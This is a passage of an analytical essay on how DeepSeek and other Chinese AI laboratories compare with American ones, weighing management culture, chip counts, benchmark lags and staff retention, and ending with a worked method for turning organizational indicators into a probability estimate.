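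DeepSeek's independence from investors was only partly a choice. Liang said in 2024 that he had no plans to raise money soon, and that more investment did not produce more innovation. Patel and colleagues report that High-Flyer had funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors showed little interest in an AI company without a business model. No outside investor could demand a product or a return, which probably made it easier to spend months on the design of a model.

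DeepSeek could let its staff use chips freely only because it had plenty of them. Patel and colleagues put its staff at about 150 in January 2025, though they may have counted only technical staff, since the V3 paper lists more authors than that. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s alone would come to about 67 chips per employee, though the hedge fund used some of them for trading. A company with thousands of researchers and millions of customers would need a far larger fleet to give its staff the same freedom. DeepSeek also advertised unlimited access to tens of thousands of chips in its job postings, so hardware helped it recruit. Because the chips made this style of management possible, an analyst can't neatly divide DeepSeek's success between the two.

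### From a personal project to V2

Compressed attention memory, a method that shrinks the data a model stores while it writes an answer, is the best-documented example of this system at work. It began when a young researcher, whom Liang does not name, was summarizing how the attention step in language models had developed. The researcher thought of designing an alternative, though nobody had assigned the task.

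DeepSeek then formed a team to develop the idea, and getting it to work took months and a great deal of chip time. The method appeared in V2 in May 2024. According to the V2 paper's abstract, the model could produce text up to 5.76 times as fast as DeepSeek's previous large model. V2's other main invention, its way of dividing the model into experts, contributed to that speed.

DeepSeek passed some of the saving on to customers. It charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk's translation. Zhipu, a Chinese startup, cut one of its prices five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

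Staff freedom mattered most at the start of the project. An AI researcher told Liang's interviewer that most companies would have stopped an attempt to improve on the standard design before anyone tried it, because few people believed they could do it. After that, the project needed chips, colleagues and a manager willing to commit both for months. A laboratory with equally curious staff but little hardware might have produced a good small experiment but not V2.

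This is only one example, though, and it was chosen because it succeeded. If researchers do spend up to half their time on their own projects, most of those projects presumably fail, and DeepSeek has not published a list of them. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether self-chosen projects did better than assigned ones.

### Laboratories with more hardware or state support

ByteDance had more money than DeepSeek and almost certainly more chips. When Liang's 2024 interview appeared, High-Flyer was reportedly the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 A100s. ByteDance also paid well and recruited from the same universities. Yet according to Liang, the giants' models cost much more to run than DeepSeek's, and the giants matched its prices only at a loss. Fortune (2025) describes the large Chinese technology firms as releasing chatbots and running flashy marketing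 campaigns while DeepSeek concentrated on research.

That difference in goals makes it hard to attribute DeepSeek's success to its management style. ByteDance had to use chips and staff to serve customers, which DeepSeek was free to neglect. Given the same task, ByteDance's usual managers might have produced a model like V3. DeepSeek's ranking above ByteDance is also open to dispute. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's account of the investor meeting insisted that no serious researcher would place DeepSeek above Doubao, ByteDance's model. An online comment is weak evidence, but someone who judges AI capacity by products and users may well rank ByteDance higher.

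Departure counts are hard to compare between labs of different sizes. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed model team within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. DeepSeek had four departures, but its AI workforce is much smaller than ByteDance's, and four people are 13 percent of its Key Team.

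Baidu started early but had weak results. A headhunter quoted in *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026) says its model team was the first that rivals poached from. Its engineers may have left because the company managed them badly, or because its chatbot had disappointed and other firms were paying more. In the second case, an analyst who blamed Baidu's weak results on the departures would be mistaking an effect for a cause.

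The Beijing Academy of AI is the clearest state-run example. It had government support and early fame for Wu Dao 2.0, but in 2024 its researchers reportedly warned China's premier that the country depended on foreign models. Its plagiarized 2022 review paper looks like the work of graduate students rushing to meet deadlines, in a culture quite unlike the one Liang describes. But the Chinese media only speculated about that pressure, and they were looking for something to blame after the scandal.

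### The halo effect

People tend to rate a company's leadership, culture and staff more highly when they know it has succeeded, and lower when they know it has failed. This is called the halo effect, and it affects almost every description of DeepSeek written after January 2025.

One of Liang's former business partners remembered meeting, before the company was famous, a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips and couldn't explain what for (*Financial Times*, cited in Fortune, 2025). The partner thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could do such a thing. After R1, commentators took the same single-mindedness as evidence of vision. If V3 had failed, they could have blamed Liang, a hedge fund manager, for hiring inexperienced graduates, setting no targets, ignoring customers and letting anyone use expensive machines without asking.

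Liang described his hiring and his open cluster six months before R1, so nobody invented those claims to explain R1's success. But V2 had already made him a minor celebrity, and his interviewer plainly admired him. Zegart said in the 2025 podcast that DeepSeek had surprised investors and the CIA but not Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed it for a couple of years. Its published work is more likely to have impressed them than its office culture.

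That published work is the most reliable evidence about the team. Developing compressed attention memory and V3's training methods required skilled people, regardless of what Liang says about how he treats them. The evidence is much weaker on which of his practices mattered, because many unsuccessful laboratories may have shared them. Young graduates from elite universities work throughout the Chinese AI industry. Liang predicted in 2024 that only two or three of the six other leading model startups would survive, and the headhunter in 徐's article describes rivals later dividing up those companies' staff. If most of the six also had flat structures and self-directed researchers, those traits can't explain why DeepSeek did better.

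A fair test would take all the Chinese laboratories that existed in 2023 and record how each was run at the time before looking at their results. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to believe that DeepSeek's people were unusually good and to remain undecided about whether the lack of overtime helped.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek is no longer the small, self-funded laboratory that Liang described in 2024. In June 2026 it announced that it would at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). In September it advertised about 150 posts for engineers with two to ten years of experience, none of them in research, according to Tao's *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (2026). DeepSeek once preferred new graduates, but it now also wants people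 who have run large systems. Its two-level hierarchy may be hard to keep with so many more staff.

Liang has also worked harder to stop people from leaving. He told investors that team stability was the greatest risk on the way to human-level AI. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reports that he made investors promise not to recruit his employees or encourage them to found competitors. 投资界 adds that important and long-serving staff now hold valuable stock options, and that few departures have become public since the fundraising began.

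DeepSeek's record on openness is mixed. It has released every model since R1 under a license that lets anyone use and modify it, and has kept publishing technical papers. It has described its data only in general terms, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes it as saying that it also uses proprietary datasets licensed from other companies. It has become more guarded about itself. Liang told investors that he did not want individual researchers treated as heroes. When his remarks leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek reportedly told prospective backers that it was suspending its second funding round (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). It completed the round that autumn.

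The state began paying closer attention in January 2025, when Chinese television showed Liang at a government symposium with officials and the heads of state-owned companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. But Liang kept the state at a distance in the first funding round. Observers had expected a national chip fund to lead it, but he supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Many more state investors joined the second round, and state investors contributed about 19 percent of the money across both rounds, according to 智东西. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, was among the largest contributors.

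DeepSeek's chip purchases now also tie it to national policy. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 processors, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang told investors that DeepSeek needed the chips less than those companies did and had bought them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. He also said the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk doubts he meant this literally and suggests he wanted to assure investors that he would be careful with their money.

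## How well hardware predicts results

Computing power is a good guide to which organizations can build the most advanced models, but a much poorer guide to how well a particular model will perform. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to training compute. Across all 809 models, training compute explained only 32 percent of the differences in scores.

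### Training compute and test scores

Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and corrected it for guessing. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a model that got half the questions right would get about 69 percent right with the added compute. The period effect covers methods that improve for everyone, the developer effect covers what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to a single model.

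Developer effects explained 14 percent of the differences among the 809 models, and peculiarities of single models explained 47 percent. These shares partly reflect the sample. Most of the 809 are adaptations of 211 base models, and the study usually gives an adaptation the same compute as its base, so many models have equal compute but different scores. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45 percent.

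Mertens and colleagues measured progress at the frontier by comparing the top models at the start and end of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The equation predicts that this much extra compute would add 2.9. Better shared methods added 0.7 and the developer's advantage added 0.3, but the score lost 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

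This comparison rests on two models, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate that is about 1,200 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's V3. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still much larger than any other factor's. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute remained the main driver, but this removed the large closed models that matter most to the claim.

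DeepSeek does surprisingly badly in the study, getting only 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. That was the lowest figure among the ten major companies; Microsoft's was 60. These estimates average each company's models, excluding reasoning models such as R1. Small models can also look more efficient than they are if a larger "teacher" model helped train them, because the equation doesn't count the teacher's compute. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers' larger models, their coefficients implied that DeepSeek got about seven times as much out of its compute as Meta did.

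Efficiency varied almost as much within companies. Even after the equation adjusted for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. Knowing that a laboratory is efficient is therefore not enough to predict how well its next model will perform either.

### Chips for finding better methods

Chips might matter even more if laboratories also need them to discover better methods. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay from Epoch AI, reports that AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, not final training runs.

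*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates by extrapolation that two changes account for 88 percent of efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. The first was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The second was the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. Some of what looks like steady progress in methods may therefore result from growing budgets, and a laboratory whose budget isn't growing may not get the fourfold yearly improvement that Amodei and others cite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also estimates algorithmic progress, had too few models of different sizes to test whether that progress depends on scale.

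Developing a new method can take little computing power, however. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or with only eight H100s. For the innovations that did take significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

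Barnett's list contains only ideas that worked, but a laboratory also spends computing power on ideas that fail. It must also check that a method that helps a small model still helps a large one, which is why DeepSeek trained two sizeable test models before relying on 8-bit arithmetic. Still, the two studies are compatible, because a laboratory with few chips can invent a method that mainly benefits competitors with many, especially if it publishes the method.

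In an essay, Epoch AI asks whether a laboratory can make up for having a tenth of its rivals' computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI doubts that smaller laboratories can invent methods faster, because larger ones also have talented staff and pay them more. Copying helps, but large laboratories can also copy small ones, and a follower that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers most, and guesses that it could cut the compute they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

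### What Chinese laboratories say about their chips

Leaders of Chinese laboratories mostly agree that hardware holds them back. Liang, who was raising money, told investors in 2026 that computing resources were China's biggest gap with the United States. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, as saying that the gap in AI might be widening. Tang's pessimism is more convincing than Liang's because Zhipu had just sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had good reason to sound confident.

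Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that month that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its supply to meet customers' demands, according to Bloomberg. He saw at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

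National figures support these complaints. Only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chinese-made chips have been hard to use for training. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, after the authorities encouraged it to. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. People in the industry told the newspaper that the Ascend chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower connections and weaker software. The account came from unnamed sources, but it shows how converting between chips by their published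 arithmetic rates can mislead. ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C as about three-quarters of an H100, but these chips add nothing to a laboratory's training capacity if it can't complete a training run on them.

Huawei's data centers are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

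### DeepSeek's models from R1 to V4

DeepSeek released its next generation of models, V4, in April 2026, 16 months after V3, and kept improving its existing models in the meantime. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has tested several of them. The table gives the share of problems each model solved. The older results come from CAISI's report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and testing conditions may have changed slightly between reports.

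| Model | Released | Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Competition math (OTIS-AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 25% | 73% | 58% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 45% | 81% | 73% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 55% | 79% | 78% |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 74% | 90% | 97% |

DeepSeek's success with R1 was not a fluke, but American models were improving too. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek trailed American developers in performance and cost. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

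DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On competition math, V4 did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of those American models. On a private CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44 percent to Opus's 60. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 percent to Opus's 63. Developers can prepare for public tests, on purpose or by accident, so the private results deserve more weight. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

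### How far behind the followers are

Most measures of lag count the time since a leader first performed as well as a follower's newest model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model equaled one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better. A figure taken on a release date therefore understates the follower's usual lag.

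CAISI uses a method from educational testing that gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. The method assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same method.

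Other evaluators concentrate on cybersecurity, where the lag matters to governments because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry estimates it for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an online comparison, covers 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from the private.

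| Source | Model or group | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | best Chinese models | many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models | many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | four fields | about 6 months |
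| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | many benchmarks combined | about 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | best open-weight models | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | best open-weight models | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

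The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these rows largely describe the same few laboratories. The three-month and eight-month figures can both be right because they refer to different models, dates and tests. All the figures compare released models, and leaders may have better ones they keep private.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the task. It beat the best American models in a test of building web pages and contradicted estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting a web browser's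 engine, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so in about 20. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a model can catch up in coding and still trail in other fields.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's newer figure is lower than the six to ten months it measured in cybersecurity through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which would fit the view that reasoning models were briefly cheap to replicate.

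Almost all these lags are shorter than a chip count would imply. Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter each year. If the follower's compute stays constant, it can match the leader's result after about 20 months. If its compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which worldwide additions of AI computing capacity have been growing, it can do so after 12 months. Of the lags in the table, only Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months is that long.

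Followers probably do better than their hardware would suggest because they copy the leaders, distill their models and save compute by skipping experiments the leaders have already run. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was surprised that the leaders' greater computing power had not widened their lead, according to 4o4 AI. He added that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. If so, the true lag is somewhat longer than the benchmarks indicate.

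### Unused chips and disappointing models

In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that many of China's new AI data centers were unused. It cited Chinese press accounts that up to 80 percent of the newly built capacity was idle. Local governments and companies with little experience in AI had rushed to build the centers after ChatGPT appeared. Some were in remote regions, where power was cheap but connections were too slow to serve users well. Others were meant for training models, when more of the demand was for running finished ones.

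The 80 percent is a rough figure from the trade press. If it was right, a count of this new capacity would have overstated the amount in use by a factor of five. Chinese laboratories could be short of chips while other chips sat idle, because the idle ones were often of the wrong type, in the wrong place or badly connected.

Meta made better use of its chips, but its results still disappointed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in October 2024 that the company was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, about 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. A special version of the larger one, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

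Maverick took 2.38 million chip-hours to train, according to Meta's documentation, which is less than the 2.664 million that DeepSeek reports for V3's pretraining. An analyst who counted Meta's chips would have been wrong partly because Meta used so few of them for the models it released. Meta was also training a much larger model, Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters, on more than 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this required at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times V3's pretraining compute. Meta postponed Behemoth, and Epoch AI's essay mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model. Meta then went on a hiring spree, which suggests that its managers did not think chips were the main problem.

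Some other companies with plenty of hardware have done less well than expected. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, were probably inefficient for their size. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but in December 2026 its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

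Hardware doesn't determine how the leading American companies rank either. PodRocket cites estimates that Google has about 25 percent of AI computing power, Meta and OpenAI 11 percent each, and Anthropic 6 percent. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026.

### Matching, leading and serving

To judge whether a laboratory can match an existing model, an analyst needs to know only whether it has enough chips for the necessary runs, and the number required keeps falling. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. Newer training methods make even training compute harder to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to further post-training of the same base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A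 calculation from parameters and pretraining tokens would give the two models identical compute. A chip count can show that a laboratory is unable to match an existing model only if the count is very low and fairly certain, and the January 2025 counts of DeepSeek's chips were neither very low nor fairly certain.

Chip counts are much better evidence of who will advance the frontier. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. American companies also have more money and attract many of the best researchers, so the pattern does not prove that chips are the cause. But together with the evidence on training compute, it suggests that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' hardware is unlikely to overtake them and stay ahead. Chip counts are little help in predicting which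 of several well-supplied companies will lead.

Hardware most directly limits a laboratory's ability to serve users, and Lin's complaint about Alibaba suggests that heavy use can also slow research. Serving users may also help a laboratory improve its models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may be able to train directly on users' feedback, and that only real revenue attracts further investment.

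The usual count can mislead even here because, as Bogaart and colleagues note, new chips can improve at running models much faster than their arithmetic rates suggest. Epoch AI has built a separate index of how well chips run models. The model matters too. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, and V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests.

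## Using organizational indicators in an estimate

An analyst can't tell from chip counts which of several well-supplied laboratories will lead, or whether a poorly supplied one will catch up unusually fast. The analyst could try to answer these questions with organizational indicators, which are observable signs of how well a laboratory's staff work together and learn, and whether they stay. But nobody seems to have tested whether these indicators predict the quality of an AI laboratory's next model. The nine below are proposals, drawn mostly from nuclear history and DeepSeek, and an analyst should use them to adjust a hardware-based estimate, not to replace it.

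### Nine indicators

| Indicator | What to observe | Where | What it should predict | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff continuity | share of one major paper's authors who are also on the next | author lists | whether the team keeps its tacit knowledge | people change projects without leaving; a stagnant team is stable too |
| Reproduction time | months from a leader's release to a comparable model | release dates, outside tests | speed of the next catch-up | distillation shortens it |
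| Disclosed utilization | share of the chips' peak rate achieved; restarted runs | technical reports | how much training compute the chips will yield | it depends on the number format, and laboratories choose which runs to describe |
| Access to chips | chips per researcher; who approves experiments | interviews, job postings | how many new ideas the staff can try | managers describe themselves; freedom is cheap when chips are plentiful |
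| Release rhythm | time between models and the gain from each | release notes, outside tests | steady learning | small updates can hide a stalled flagship |
| Methods adopted by rivals | competitors' use of the laboratory's inventions | technical reports, shared code | ability to go beyond copying | adoption comes late, and secret methods stay invisible |
| Turnover of leaders | departures of founders and heads of research | news, career profiles | delays and changes of plan | success attracts poachers |
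| Political appointments | managers with official ties but little technical record | company filings, biographies | interference in technical decisions | a well-connected manager may protect the engineers |
| Imposed deadlines | dates or technical choices set by officials or owners | announcements, staff accounts | rushed work and failed runs | some deadlines help; staff complain more after a failure |

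Nuclear history offers some evidence that political appointments and imposed deadlines are useful indicators, but there is almost none from AI. Both hurt Iraq's bomb project, yet analysts who judge a foreign program by such traits can be badly wrong, as Hymans was about North Korea and Groves was about the Soviet Union. The closest AI example is DeepSeek, which reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips at the authorities' urging. No published study seems to have counted political appointments or imposed deadlines across AI laboratories, or compared who approves their experiments.

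Other indicators are easier to measure. Several groups track how long followers take to match leaders, and outsiders have calculated utilization for a few models. Staff turnover is the most measured, largely because recruiters and investors want the data.

### Attempts to measure staff and teams

Zegart and Johnston measured continuity at DeepSeek by counting the people named on all five of its early papers, and found 31. Four of them were core contributors to both R1 and the coding version of V2, so a small group probably carried much experience from one model to the next.

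DeepSeek's author lists allow a more direct check, because they mark people who have left. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* names 150 researchers and engineers and marks ten as departed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the next generation, marks ten of about 270. Of the 140 who were still on the team in V3's list, at least 121 were still there in V4's, 16 months later. That is 86 percent, or about 80 percent over two years if people kept leaving at the same rate. The true figure may be higher, since a few people listed by initials in V3 seem to appear under their full names in V4.

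The lists also show departures that the press missed or dated late. Luo Fuli joined Xiaomi in November 2025, but the February 2025 revision of the V3 report already marks Luo as departed. That revision also marks Yiyang Ma as departed, but V4's list includes Ma without a mark, so some departures may be temporary. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had marked more V3 contributors as departed, including Chengda Lu and Guanting Chen.

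For American companies, the best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers. It took employees hired at least two years earlier and calculated what percentage were still at the company at the end of their second year. Fortune (2025) instead described the same percentages as covering people hired over the last two years, which would include many who had barely had time to leave.

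SignalFire also compared how fast companies were hiring and losing engineers, according to figures reported by OODA Loop, a technology news site. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British firm, calculated a similar ratio from public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
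|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |

Zeki's figures are for 2025, except the one for Google DeepMind, which is for the third quarter of 2026. Zeki and SignalFire rank the companies in the same order by hires per departure, but Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is eight times SignalFire's. The two firms count different kinds of staff, so one firm's figures aren't comparable with the other's.

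Hires per departure is a poor measure of stability because it depends so much on growth. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 people and lose ten in a year. If one hires 20 and the other hires 150, their ratios are 2 and 15, although their staff were equally likely to leave. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 percent a year and Google DeepMind's by 27 percent, which probably explains much of the difference between their ratios.

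Two-year retention avoids this problem, but it is only weakly related to results. Meta had the lowest rate of the four companies and then released Llama 4, which disappointed. OpenAI's rate was only three points higher, and it released the first of the new reasoning models. Four companies are far too few to show whether retention matters.

Leaders' departures are easy to notice but hard to interpret. Four co-founders left Thinking Machines, a well-funded American startup, within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). In August 2026, Google DeepMind lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other prominent researchers to a new company, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control. Google still has plenty of chips, so anyone who believes leadership matters could write down a forecast now of how its models will rank at the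 end of 2027. That would be a fairer test than explaining the ranking afterward.

Studies of research teams outside the leading laboratories offer limited help. *Constructing BERT Models* (Cao and Li, 2026) examined 4,208 papers about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its descendants. Later descendants came from larger and more experienced teams but received fewer citations. The study measured attention, not how well the models worked. Its result is a reason not to judge a team by citations, since a laboratory that starts a line of research will collect more of them than one that improves it.

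Badev (2026), in *Team Stability*, studied economists at the Federal Reserve Board, who divide their time between assigned policy work and research with colleagues they choose. In Badev's model, a team is stable if every member would rather stay than leave or work alone. The unstable teams were mostly large groups of new arrivals that managers seemed to have put together, which fits the idea that self-chosen teams hold together better. But changes in the amount of assigned work seemed to affect who worked with whom more than how much research they produced in total, which is a reason for caution about Liang's claim that researchers need half their time to themselves.

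### From indicators to a probability

An analyst who uses these signs needs a procedure that would catch mistakes. The analyst has to replace the vague question of whether a laboratory will catch up with a question about a specific event and date. For example, the question could be whether the laboratory will release a model by 31 December 2027 that equals the best American model of a year earlier on a named private test.

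It also helps to list other possible outcomes, including a change in the laboratory's goal. At least one American estimate of Libya's nuclear program explicitly left out major political change, even though political analysts had already noticed that giving up such weapons would be a natural next step for Qadafi, according to *Case Study: Libya*.

The starting probability comes from hardware and past experience. If the laboratory clearly can't get enough chips for the necessary training and experiments, the probability is close to zero, whatever its culture. If it can, the analyst should ask how often comparable laboratories have managed something similar. Two successes among twenty would give a base rate of 10 percent. With so few cases, one more or one fewer success would change that to 15 or 5 percent, so the figure is only approximate.

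The analyst then writes down a dated score for each indicator before anyone knows the result. The score is a likelihood ratio, which is the share of successful laboratories that show the indicator divided by the share of unsuccessful ones that do. If 60 percent of successful laboratories kept most of their authors and 20 percent of unsuccessful ones did, the ratio for staff continuity is three. If 90 percent of both groups hired young graduates, the ratio is one, and that indicator does not help predict success. Nobody has collected these frequencies for AI laboratories, so for now the ratios are guesses and should stay fairly close to one. Even guessing well requires the knowledge of foreign research that the WMD Commission wanted analysts to have time to acquire.

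The analyst should next consider direct tests of models the laboratory has already released, which usually deserve more weight than facts about its management. A laboratory whose current model does well on a private test has shown that its methods work, however it is managed. But the analyst should count only what the test adds to the indicators, because good engineering may already have given the laboratory a high score on several of them.

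The result should be a number, with a separate note on the quality of the evidence. American intelligence agencies rarely did this. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) surveyed 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates written between 1964 and 1994. Only 16 gave any probability as a number, and 200 discussed a single possibility without explaining the alternatives. Only one, on the crisis in the Soviet Union in 1990, gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes.

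Friedman and Zeckhauser also found that estimates confused likelihood with confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and confidence depends on how good the evidence for that chance is. Someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but an analyst who gives a secretive laboratory a 25 percent chance of success should usually have low confidence in that estimate.

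### A worked example

Take a starting probability of 10 percent, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that the indicators together have a likelihood ratio of three:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25 percent. Favorable organizational evidence has greatly raised the estimated chance of success, but failure is still more likely.

Multiplying the ratios overstates the odds when indicators share a cause. Low turnover, free access to chips and the absence of deadlines may all follow from one fact, such as a rich founder who pays for everything. If each has a ratio of three, the first raises the estimate to 25 percent and the other two then add nothing. An analyst who multiplied all three would raise the odds 27-fold to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Most real indicators overlap only partly, so a sensible analyst would group those with a likely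 common cause and give each group one score.

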